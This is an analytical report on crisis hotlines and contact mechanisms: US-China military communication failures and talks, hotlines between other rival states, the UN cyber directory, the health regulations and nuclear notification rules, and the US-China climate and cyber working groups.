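On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane landed on the island without permission, and China detained its crew of 24. Calls on the hotline again went unanswered, according to Karson and Koh. The silence was more awkward this time because Washington urgently wanted to know whether the crew were safe and whether Chinese technicians were taking the plane apart.

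The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, dealt with the Chinese foreign ministry instead. China released the crew after 11 days, once he had signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing. An early call might have spared Washington some anxious hours, but it probably would not have freed the crew much sooner, because the two governments disagreed about who had caused the collision and whether American planes should be flying there. The United States also cut contacts afterwards, when the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, restricted exchanges between the two militaries for months.

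### An emergency line that takes appointments

The 2008 military line is called both the Direct Telephone Link and the Defense Telephone Link. In 2015 the two governments added written procedures for using it in a crisis. But a call needs 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh. Under that rule, the governments could not use the line to discuss a collision like the one near Hainan until at least two days after it happened.

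The calls that General Milley made to reassure his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, fit this pattern. Milley described them to the US Senate in September 2021. He made the first, on 30 October 2020, on the defence secretary's instructions. The Chinese side asked for the second on 31 December, about a week before a crowd stormed the US Capitol. Officials scheduled it for 8 January, which happened to be two days after the riot, so Milley also had to explain that the American government was stable. The call became famous for calming Chinese fears about the riot.

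These are the best-documented cases in which the Chinese military wanted to talk at a tense moment. They differ from Belgrade and Hainan in ways that probably mattered. No Chinese citizen had just died, so Li did not risk appearing to forgive anyone. The Americans were also offering to tell Chinese commanders whether they were about to be attacked, which the commanders badly wanted to know. The fear had been building for weeks, so a delay of a few days was tolerable.

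### Pelosi, the balloon and the repairs

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. Beijing, which regards the island as part of China, announced eight countermeasures on 5 August. It cancelled three sets of military meetings: talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and the maritime safety talks. It also broke off cooperation on climate change and several kinds of law enforcement. The Defense Telephone Link was not on the list, but Karson and Koh argue that cancelling so many of the contacts around it made the link unusable.

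The next test came within six months, on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Washington said it was a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon blown off course. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recounts that the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

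China's defence ministry explained its refusal five days later, though people often cite this as a call that nobody answered. Its spokesman, Tan Kefei, said the United States had used force and so failed to create the right atmosphere for talks between the two militaries. An American official reading that explanation would have learned something about Beijing's mood. The United States was cancelling contacts that week too. The day before the shoot-down, Secretary of State Antony Blinken had postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon.

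The United States and China began restoring contact through their most senior officials. Private meetings in Vienna and Malta between Sullivan and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, prepared the way for the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023, according to *Don't Blink*, a survey of the two countries' channels by the Washington think tank CSIS. Their top generals spoke by video that December. In May 2024 Austin and a new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, met in Singapore and confirmed plans for a working group on crisis communications, Semafor reported.

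The improvement lasted about a year, until Dong declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos in November 2024. Robertson (2024) reports in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that this was the first such breakdown since the restoration. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Samaa TV quoted Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, as saying that he and Dong had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and deescalate any problems".

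In July 2026 a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, told guests at the Chinese embassy in Washington that military communication was "stronger than it has been in years". Robson (2026) reported the speech and the ambassador's reply, which named four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. Disputes over these might end the period of better communication.

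### The talks that keep coming back

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) dates from January 1998 and predates all of these crises. Under it, officers from the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. It was inspired by the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement but left out that agreement's rules. The two governments added rules for encounters between ships in a legally non-binding memorandum in 2014 and extended them to aircraft in 2015.

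The MMCA talks have lasted a long time, but with interruptions. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation missed a scheduled video session. The US command in the Pacific accused China of failing to honour its commitments, while the Chinese navy said that the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda. China cancelled the talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, in Hawaii. A year later, the talks still went ahead in Shanghai in the week that Trump announced steep new tariffs. According to CSIS, this was the first contact between the two militaries since he had returned to office.

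They met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. They reviewed how both sides had carried out the rules on encounters and discussed ways to improve safety, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). It was the second round that year, after one in June mentioned by China Daily (2026). In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a Chinese military expert said that regular talks could reduce miscalculation and friction. This is also the standard American argument for such talks, and Global Times is not known for repeating American arguments.

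The talks have probably lasted because they are easy to restart. The participants are mostly mid-ranking officers discussing collisions that neither navy wants, and they don't have to settle whether American ships belong in the South China Sea. It is much less clear that the talks make anyone safer. The Hainan collision happened three years after they began. The Pentagon counted more than 180 dangerous Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported far fewer after the November 2023 summit, but the decline began before the maritime talks resumed. An order from the Chinese leadership to fly more carefully would explain that timing better than the talks would.

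### Four explanations

Officers may not be allowed to talk until the leadership has decided what to say. Senior Colonel Chen Xi, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said in October 2026 that diplomacy between heads of state plays a "guiding role" in military relations. The Chinese military belongs to the Communist Party, and a general who improvised with an American would take a personal risk for little reward. Xi Jinping's purges have presumably made officers more cautious. Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister in October 2023, after seven months. Liu Zhenli, the general who took the video call that December, came under investigation in January 2026.

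This is a good explanation for the first hours after the Hainan collision, when Beijing was still working out what had happened. It does not explain 1999 on its own, because Jiang was himself the leader, although he may have wanted agreement among his colleagues first. It cannot explain 2022 or 2023, when the leadership had clearly decided to refuse the calls.

A second explanation starts from Chinese objections to American patrols. An article in China-US Focus contrasts an American emphasis on crisis management with a Chinese emphasis on crisis prevention. Washington believes it may operate anywhere international law permits, so it wants a way to deal with the encounters that result. Beijing wants to prevent those encounters, and Li Shangfu told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign military ships and aircraft not to come close to China.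 This is again the moral hazard argument that a good crisis line helps the intruder.

That argument doesn't explain most of the refusals, because only the 2001 case followed an American patrol. The Belgrade bombing was in Europe, the balloon was Chinese and over America, and the refusals of 2022 and 2024 were about Taiwan. The Pentagon's count of interceptions during those years implies that cutting contacts didn't stop the patrols either. The argument better explains why the lines are so poor, since a government that sees little benefit in an instant connection has no reason to give up a rule requiring 48 hours' notice.

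The other two explanations overlap. China can stay silent to show displeasure, as it did over the balloon, according to Tan's statement. It can also suspend a channel as a penalty, to make Washington regret an action or hesitate before the next one, as it did after US arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. A suspension doesn't reduce China's exports or risk lives, and it is easy to reverse at the next summit. The penalty may not change much, since the United States has kept selling arms to Taiwan, but it lets a government under pressure at home show that it has responded.

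The table gives a judgement on how well each explanation fits each case.

| Case | Leadership had not decided | Objection to US patrols | Message of displeasure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombing, 1999 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Hainan collision, 2001 | Yes, at first | Yes | Possibly | Little sign of it |
| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Balloon, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Partly |
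| Laos meeting, 2024 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Displeasure fits the most cases, which should reassure American planners a little. In each of those cases the damage was already done: the bombs had fallen, the plane had landed, the balloon was in the sea. Beijing could safely stay silent because nobody was about to shoot. Chinese leaders might answer at once if they thought missiles were minutes away, and their interest in talking to Milley suggests this. But if American officials get used to reading silence as displeasure, they could misread it when it means something worse.

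The Chinese scholar Zhang Tuosheng, whom CSIS cites, argues that the lack of crisis management arrangements makes military conflict more likely. The American specialist Michael Swaine says unofficial talks have produced many proposals for such arrangements, but the governments have put few into effect.

### The memorandum of 2026

At the September 2026 summit, the two militaries agreed to conclude another arrangement, a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention, "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. Xinhua listed this after its eight numbered outcomes, beside a promise to keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemen.

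The working group that Austin and Dong had planned met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November in Washington. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation, led the Chinese. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), relaying the American readout, reported that they discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. In the Chinese defence ministry's account, the first item was carrying out what the two presidents had agreed. Neither account reported a signing.

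On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the two sides were trying to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit, and that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks. If so, the American side caused this delay, after two decades of complaining about Chinese delays. The Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting at the summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), did not mention the memorandum, nor did the Chinese account of the maritime talks that ended the next day. By the end of November neither government had announced a signing.

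The two militaries already had a 2008 agreement on a telephone line and crisis procedures from 2015, but Austin's call still did not get through in 2023. A third document will not help much if Beijing can decline calls as freely as before. Its text is not public, though, and it could help by shortening the notice for a call or letting a duty officer answer without asking a minister.

### Other rivals' telephones

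India and Pakistan used the same military hotline twice within four days in May 2025, with opposite results. The line dates from the 1970s and connects their directors general of military operations, who run each army's day-to-day operations and whose staffs normally speak every week. On 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck sites in Pakistan that it said belonged to terrorists. The Indian director, Rajiv Ghai, later said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who brusquely turned him down and warned of a severe response. On 10 May, after heavy exchanges of missiles and drones, the two directors agreed by telephone to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Indian time.

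The governments give different accounts of that second call. India says Pakistan rang at 3:35 p.m. and the officers settled the matter directly. Pakistan's military says it never asked for a ceasefire and that India had wanted one since its first strikes. Trump said the United States had mediated, which Pakistan welcomed and India denied. American officials had been phoning both capitals. The hotline may therefore have relayed an agreement that others had largely arranged, but the two armies still needed the same stopping time, and the two officers on the line could order it.

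American and Russian officers in Syria talked even more often. From 2015 they used a telephone line between their air headquarters to keep their planes apart. In June 2017, after an American fighter shot down a Syrian government plane, Russia announced it was suspending its cooperation. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said the same day that the two sides were still talking. Moscow seems to have wanted to protest while keeping its pilots safe.

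A denial made over that line also led to many deaths. In February 2018, a force that included Russian mercenaries advanced on an American outpost near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. American officers called the Russians, who said the force was not theirs, and American aircraft then destroyed much of it. Moscow maintained that no Russian servicemen had taken part, but later acknowledged that several dozen citizens of Russia and neighbouring countries had been killed or injured. The call did not prevent these casualties, but it probably helped both governments treat the battle as something other than a fight between their armies.

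North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls on 7 April 2023. Until then, officials had made routine calls to each other at nine in the morning and five in the afternoon. Seoul called the silence unilateral and irresponsible, and Pyongyang gave no explanation. Yet North Korea has kept using a separate line to the American-led United Nations Command at the border. In October 2024, when its soldiers were about to blow up roads within sight of armed South Koreans, its army sent the American side a message about construction work near the frontier. It said it wanted to prevent misjudgement and accidental conflict.

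Japan and China opened a hotline between their defence ministries in 2023. Japan said that on 6 December 2025 Chinese carrier-based fighters twice aimed their radar at Japanese fighters near Okinawa, which it considers dangerous because pilots can use such radar to guide missiles. Japanese media, citing officials, reported that Tokyo then tried the hotline and nobody answered. In its public defence, Beijing said that its navy had announced the flight training beforehand, and Chinese state media published a recording of a Chinese ship telling a Japanese ship about it. Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, accepted that this message had arrived but said it lacked the details needed to avoid danger.

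### What separates the calls that got through

Calls seem more likely to get through when the officers speaking control the forces in question and have spoken often before, as they had in South Asia and Syria. Austin and Clinton were asking to speak with a senior politician, and such a conversation is a public event even if its transcript is never published. But North Korea abandoned the Korean lines overnight, even though they were also used routinely.

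A better predictor is whether the person receiving the call needs something from it that day. Pakistan's director of operations had no use for an Indian explanation on 7 May, but by 10 May he needed a time to stop fighting. North Korea ignores Seoul but writes to the Americans when its own soldiers might get shot. Chinese generals wanted to hear from Milley whether an attack was coming. This rule is nearly circular, though, because the clearest sign that a government needed a call is usually that it answered.

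There are too few cases to estimate the failure rate precisely. American and Chinese presidents, ministers or top generals attempted a call during these tense moments in five familiar cases: 1999, 2001, 2020, 2021 and 2023. Two calls took place by arrangement, one took place nearly a week late and two failed. If the late call counts as a failure, three of the five failed, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Even that range assumes the five cases are a fair sample.

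The crisis calls that become public are almost certainly not representative. The side that placed an unanswered call has a reason to publicize it, while both sides have a reason to keep quiet about a call that quickly clears up a misunderstanding. The public learned of General Milley's calls to his Chinese counterpart because two journalists wrote a book and senators then questioned him. No one can count the crises that never started because an officer had already called to explain a missile test or a stray drone. But some of the crises that ended after a call would have ended anyway.

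Historians have Kosygin's messages to Johnson, but no one outside the Chinese leadership can yet read what Jiang's advisers told him in the week before he picked up the telephone.

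## What do directories of named contacts achieve?

Clinton and Austin had trouble getting through to Beijing, but they knew whom to call. Most governments have no such contact in most other countries. If hackers attack a small state's hospitals through servers on another continent, its officials may not know which foreign agency could get the servers switched off. A contact directory gives them an office to write to. Governments have set up directories for cyber incidents, disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, which differ mainly in what listed governments have to do.

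### The UN's list for cyber incidents

A UN expert group raised the idea of national contacts for cyber crises in 2013, and another proposed a directory in 2015. The Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory opened on 9 May 2024. In *Confidence-building measures*, a history of the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, Dominioni (2026) suggests that the directory made progress because it was feasible. Delegations could all accept a list of contacts, but they did not widely support proposals to disclose their cyber capabilities or to create a council that would decide who was behind an attack.

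On the opening day, 92 governments had named contacts. Russia's delegate put the number at 125 in July 2026, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, the UN's permanent forum on cyber security. That is about 65% of the UN's 193 members. Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025) had already counted more than 120 in October 2025, so growth has nearly stopped.

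A government can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one. Germany, for example, names its foreign office and its cybersecurity agency. The division makes sense because an engineer can trace a suspicious server but can't say whether the government was involved. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs keeps the directory, and governments write to each other directly, though they aren't required to write or answer.

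The office tests the list by emailing every contact and asking them to confirm within 24 hours. It ran the first of these "ping tests" in June 2024 and the first simulation exercise in March 2025. The number of contacts who reply is not public. The Dominican Republic asked in July 2026 for the response figures to be shared, and Russia wanted governments to be told the results so that they could deal with "dead contacts". Russia also complained that some states had listed people who had no authority to cooperate or could not be available around the clock. The number of governments that would respond at any hour is therefore probably well below 125.

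Members also have not agreed on what a message should contain. The UN office circulated a sample template in March 2025. Thailand wants it to show how urgent and how confidential a message is, while Russia wants a separate, more technical version for engineers. Dominioni lists the template among the open questions, and using it would be voluntary even if members agreed on one.

### The first complaints

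The best-documented messages sent through the UN directory are ones that states have complained about. Germany told the July 2026 session that "a certain state" had repeatedly sent it the same request. Germany's cybersecurity agency had confirmed receipt and referred the sender to a second German authority that could deal with the substance, but the identical requests continued. Russia told the same session that some governments ignored its requests for political reasons, particularly those that accused other states of cyberattacks. Neither country named the other, and the two complaints may concern different messages.

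In Germany's case the address worked, so the problem was something else. Members disagree about what the directory is for. Russia, which says the directory was its initiative, presents contact between specialists as an alternative to publicly blaming states for attacks. Germany and other European members want to keep blaming states publicly when they have the evidence, and see the directory as an addition to the channels they already use. The EU thinks the directory helps most where two governments have no other contact, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*.

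This is a good argument for small states, which have the fewest embassies and specialists, but they also have the fewest people to answer messages. Vanuatu said that the same handful of officials had to run the UN directory, a separate contact network under the new UN cybercrime convention, regional arrangements and links between technical teams. Joining a directory takes almost no effort, but a large country can make it hard for a small one to stay in by sending too many messages. Australia asked members not to overwhelm each other's contacts.

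No government is known to have described a real incident that the UN directory helped to contain. When hackers attacked Tonga's health system in 2025, help came quickly through the country's existing relationships with its partners. The Dominican Republic drew a similar lesson from a ransomware crisis in Latin America a few years earlier, when direct technical help from other countries was essential. It sees measures like the directory as a way to prepare governments to accept such help, and not necessarily as tools for responding to an incident in real time.

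### A smaller network with more practice

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, agreed on its own cyber contacts in 2013. By the OSCE's count, all but one of its members have named at least one contact. In 2016, 48 states responded to its first readiness check.

*The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study by the Berlin think tank interface, reports that the checks now take place twice a year and have become harder. In the simplest, contacts have 24 hours to confirm their details, while in the most demanding they have 48 hours to work through an invented cross-border incident. The secretariat then gives members an anonymised report on participation and response times. UNIDIR (2023) found that only a few of the secretariats that run contact lists conduct such tests.

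The contacts also meet in person. In June 2024, 86 of them came to Vienna from 51 countries, and the OSCE reported that one of its officials, Szilvia Tóth, said the network was "not simply a virtual phonebook". But *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, the OSCE's page for the project that pays for these meetings, says the network has "significant untapped potential" and still speaks of turning it from a directory into a community.

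The OSCE does not track how often members use the list, but interface found three countries that had described using it. The Czech Republic warned the other members about malicious activity against hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany has shared information on major incidents since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on a company that runs computer systems for German towns. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident.

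The Czech and German messages warned of a danger that most recipients also faced. They probably helped, and they were easy to send. Kazakhstan's request is closer to the difficult case, in which one government asks another about something that may be the other's fault. However, interface's account doesn't identify the other state or include its answer.

For that case the OSCE has a consultation procedure, which a member can invoke when it suspects another of involvement in an attack. No member has used it in a real incident, but interface rates it "widely implemented" because members tested it in exercises in 2024 and 2025. That rating seems generous, since members have had many occasions to use the procedure. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the OSCE, and its members have accused each other of a great many cyberattacks since 2013.

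### Disease outbreaks

The equivalent list for disease outbreaks comes with legal duties. Governments wrote them after the SARS epidemic. The first known patient fell ill in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. The rules then in force required reports only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. The International Health Regulations (2005), which took effect in 2007 and cover 196 states, require reports of anything that might become an international emergency.

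Each government has to name a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at all times. When a hospital or local health department reports something urgent, national officials have 48 hours to assess it. A few diseases need no further thought. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus or a new type of human influenza is always notifiable. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, borrowed this idea of an automatic trigger for their proposed rules on AI incidents. For everything else, officials work through four questions:

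- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. For example, if a city has 40 patients with severe pneumonia and nobody can identify the cause, the event is serious and unusual, so the government has to report it even if it doesn't yet know whether the disease spreads between people. It then has to keep sending what it learns, including laboratory results.

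WHO can ask a government to verify a newspaper article or a rumour without waiting for a notice, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO's director-general, advised by a committee of experts, decides whether to declare an international emergency. The affected country can give its views but has no veto.

The focal points themselves are often weak. In 2011, after the swine flu pandemic, a WHO review committee found that some lacked the authority to send WHO urgent information in time. They could be reached at any hour but had to wait for a minister's approval. Ten years later, a second committee was still asking governments to give focal points enough seniority to deal with other ministries.

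### What happened in Wuhan

WHO learned about COVID-19 from the internet. On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notices leaked within hours. On 31 December the commission posted a public statement, which WHO's office in China found on its website, while a disease-tracking service alerted WHO's headquarters to the outbreak. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 and 2 January, and China replied on 3 January with a report of 44 cases.

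China had 24 hours from the first request to reply, and its reply was about a day late. Counting from the notices of 30 December, the 48 hours to assess and 24 to notify would have run out on 2 January. China's report came three to five weeks after the first known patient's symptoms began, depending on which patient one counts as the first, compared with nearly three months for SARS. The new regulations can explain some of the difference, though China had also improved its own surveillance, and the internet had made outbreaks much harder to hide.

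The more damaging delays came after contact was established, when WHO knew exactly whom to ask and asked repeatedly. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 2 January, but no sequence was public until a Shanghai laboratory released one on 11 January. The government shared its own a day later. On 14 January the head of China's National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the virus might be spreading between people, according to documents that AP obtained. The government publicly confirmed that it was on 20 January.

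An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It criticised WHO's procedures as well as governments, since the director-general did not declare an emergency until 30 January, a week after the expert committee first met and failed to agree.

Governments also have a reason to stay quiet that no focal point can remove, which is that other countries might punish them for having an outbreak. South Africa reported the Omicron variant to WHO on 24 November 2021, promptly and with good data. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Under the fourth of the four questions, a government must report an outbreak partly because of this risk of punishment.

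The amended regulations took effect in September 2025 for most members, although the United States rejected them. They add a new category, the "pandemic emergency", above the existing one. They also require each government to have a national authority that coordinates how it carries out the rules, which on paper responds to the complaint about weak focal points. A new committee of member states will help with implementation but cannot punish anyone. The deadline for notifying WHO is still 24 hours.

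### Nuclear accidents

A list of contacts would not have helped Sweden much after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish diplomats found Soviet officials in Moscow to ask, but the officials at first said they knew of no accident. The Soviet government announced it that evening.

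Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. A state must give notice if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. It must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what happened, when and where. The convention does not define "forthwith" in hours. Each member also names a contact point that, like the IAEA, is available at all hours. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but don't have to.

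The IAEA tests this system at several levels, from checks on whether contact points respond to full-scale exercises every three to five years. Testing can also lead countries to mistake a real alert for an exercise. In June 2008 Slovenia alerted its neighbours to a leak of cooling water at its Krško nuclear plant, but its officials used the wrong form, so Austria, Hungary and Italy were first told that it was an exercise.

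The biggest real test came on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The IAEA's emergency centre was in touch with Japan's contact point, the nuclear regulator, within hours, but learned much less than it wanted. According to the IAEA's 2015 report on the accident, early communication with the contact point was difficult, and it improved after the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo and the agency posted liaison officers there.

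Japan does not seem to have hidden the accident, which was shown live on television. The regulator lacked information because the plant had lost power and many of its instruments had failed. A contact point can only pass on what its own government knows. In the meantime, other governments made their own judgements. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay 50 miles (80 kilometres) from the plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres.

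The threshold also caused trouble, because the convention leaves a government to judge whether its own release could matter to its neighbours. On 4 April the plant's operator began pumping thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the Pacific to make room for more radioactive water. South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it, and Japanese officials said the release broke no international obligation.

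In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that does not occur in nature. The IAEA asked governments whether they had released it, and none said they had. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to Russia's Mayak plant, though Russia denies this. The amounts reaching other countries were harmless, so the duty to notify may never have applied. Still, the IAEA never got an explanation, even though every government involved had a contact point.

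### The list and the duty

| | UN cyber directory | International Health Regulations | Nuclear notification convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | None; the sender decides | Certain diseases, or two of four questions | A release that may cross a border and affect safety there |
| Time limit | None, except in tests | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | "Forthwith" |
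| Neutral body in the middle? | Keeps and tests the list, but does not relay messages | WHO receives notices and can ask about rumours | IAEA receives notices and passes them on |
| Regular testing? | Yes, with no public results | Yes, by WHO's regional offices | Yes, up to full-scale exercises |

By itself, a list saves time for a government that already wants to talk. The Czech warning about hospitals reached dozens of countries without anyone having to look up their cybersecurity agencies. A list also makes each member choose an office, and regular tests reveal which offices exist only on paper. These benefits are largest for countries with few other contacts.

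The duty to reply made a difference when the other government was reluctant. WHO could tell China that it had to answer by a certain time, and anyone can now say that the answer was late. Members of the UN directory don't have to reply, so nobody can say the same about the requests Russia complains of. Russia was also free not to reply when the United States warned it about election interference in 2016. But the duty did not make China candid about how the virus spread, and WHO has no penalty for governments that aren't candid.

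The health and nuclear systems also benefit from evidence that the responsible government does not control. WHO had the Wuhan commission's website and Sweden had its radiation alarms, so they could ask a specific question, and a denial became riskier. Cyber incidents also leave evidence, but the victim, its security companies and a few intelligence agencies hold most of it and often prefer not to show it. The UN office that runs the cyber directory has no power like WHO's to act on a rumour and demand an answer.

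## Do dialogues and working groups lead to agreements?

A contact directory gives officials somewhere to send a message. Governments usually want more from a dialogue or working group, hoping that officials who keep meeting will eventually reach a substantive agreement.

In April 2013, during John Kerry's first visit to Beijing as Secretary of State, the United States and China agreed to create two working groups, one on climate change and one on cyber security. The groups provide a fairly good test of whether such channels lead to agreements. Both belonged to the same annual meeting of senior officials, the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced targets for their countries' greenhouse gas emissions. That month the Center for American Progress (2014), a Washington think tank, wrote that the cyber group had been unable even to schedule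 meetings.

### Nineteen months on climate

The climate group began with practical work, and by July 2013 it had five projects, on cleaner vehicles, electricity grids, carbon capture, energy efficiency and emissions data. The U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group (2014) reported a year later on its workshops and study tours, and on four pairings of American and Chinese carbon capture projects. One of the American partners, Summit Power, never built its plant. China had also promised to write stricter vehicle emission standards, with American technical help, by about the end of 2017. It issued the standard for cars a year early and the one for heavy lorries about six months late. Chinese leaders already wanted cleaner air, so the American help probably affected the details more than the decision.

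The emissions targets came about differently. Goodell's *How a deal was sealed* traces them to a telephone call in February 2014, when Todd Stern, the American climate envoy, asked his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, whether their presidents might make a joint statement well before the 2015 Paris climate conference. Kerry raised the idea with Xi a few days later and got a polite but cool response. Obama wrote to Xi in March. In July, officials spent a day in Beijing working out what different cuts would cost, and the Chinese said a deal would have to wait until 2015. Obama wrote again in September, and later that month a Chinese vice premier, Zhang Gaoli, told him that Xi had decided to go ahead.

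China did not offer a number until the last week of October, when it proposed that its emissions peak by 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but the Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, had already approved 2030. The United States offered to cut its own emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025.

The leaders therefore decided whether to have a deal and largely set the targets. The negotiators had more influence over the rest. They persuaded China to publish an internal goal of getting 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030, and to say that it would try to make its emissions peak early. In return, China got wording that preserved a distinction between rich and developing countries. Officials were still arguing over the text the day before the summit began.

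It is hard to say how much credit the working group deserves for this, because Stern and Xie also chaired it. In February 2014 the United States and China had agreed to use the group to share their plans for limiting emissions after 2020. Between July 2013 and July 2014, their officials met four times to discuss the future Paris agreement. The group may also have provided useful cover, since chairing it gave Stern and Xie an ordinary reason to meet while they conducted what Stern described in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)* as "essentially a secret negotiation".

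But Stern and Xie had known each other since March 2009, four years before the group existed. They got on well and met regularly, yet the Copenhagen climate conference that December still went badly. By 2014, Obama had made climate a priority of his second term and proposed a rule to cut emissions from American power plants by 30%. Chinese leaders also had more reason to worry about public anger over smog. These changes explain the different result better than the working group does. In a Harvard Law School profile, Stern himself claims only that personal trust gives negotiators a better chance of finding common ground.

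The joint announcement did affect the Paris Agreement. Stern told NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)* that it was the most important single event in reaching the agreement. He negotiated the announcement, so he could be expected to rate it highly, but the treaty's text supports him. For two decades, governments had argued over the principle that rich and developing countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". The 2014 announcement added that these responsibilities depend on "different national circumstances", which let a country's duties change as it grew richer. The Paris Agreement uses almost the same words.

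*China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, suggests that Beijing approached the 2024 Geneva talks on AI much as it had approached climate talks, partly as technical discussions and partly as a way to steady the wider relationship. If so, Beijing might value the AI dialogue even if it produces nothing on AI. The dialogue would also be an obvious thing to suspend when Beijing is angry about something else, as it suspended the climate talks in August 2022.

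### A pledge about hacking

The cyber group first met in Washington in July 2013. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, had just begun leaking documents about American surveillance, which made it awkward for American officials to complain about Chinese spying. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from American companies. China suspended the group immediately, and it never met again.

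In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers. At the end of August, with Xi due in Washington within weeks, the press reported that American officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Party's head of domestic security, to negotiate. On 25 September the presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Both still accepted spying for national security. They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline for resolving problems with each other's requests for help.

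In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. The victims were American in 182 cases and foreign in 80. According to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*, the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, reported that China seemed to be keeping its promise.

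FireEye was more cautious, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. The working group had stopped meeting by then, so it is very unlikely to have caused the decline. FireEye counted only 262 intrusions in all, so its monthly figures must include a long intrusion in every month that it lasted. A lower monthly figure could therefore mean that victims were getting better at expelling intruders, as well as that fewer were getting in. FireEye could see only its own customers' networks, and would have missed hackers who had become good at hiding.

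Three explanations for the fall are common, and the evidence fits each of them partly.

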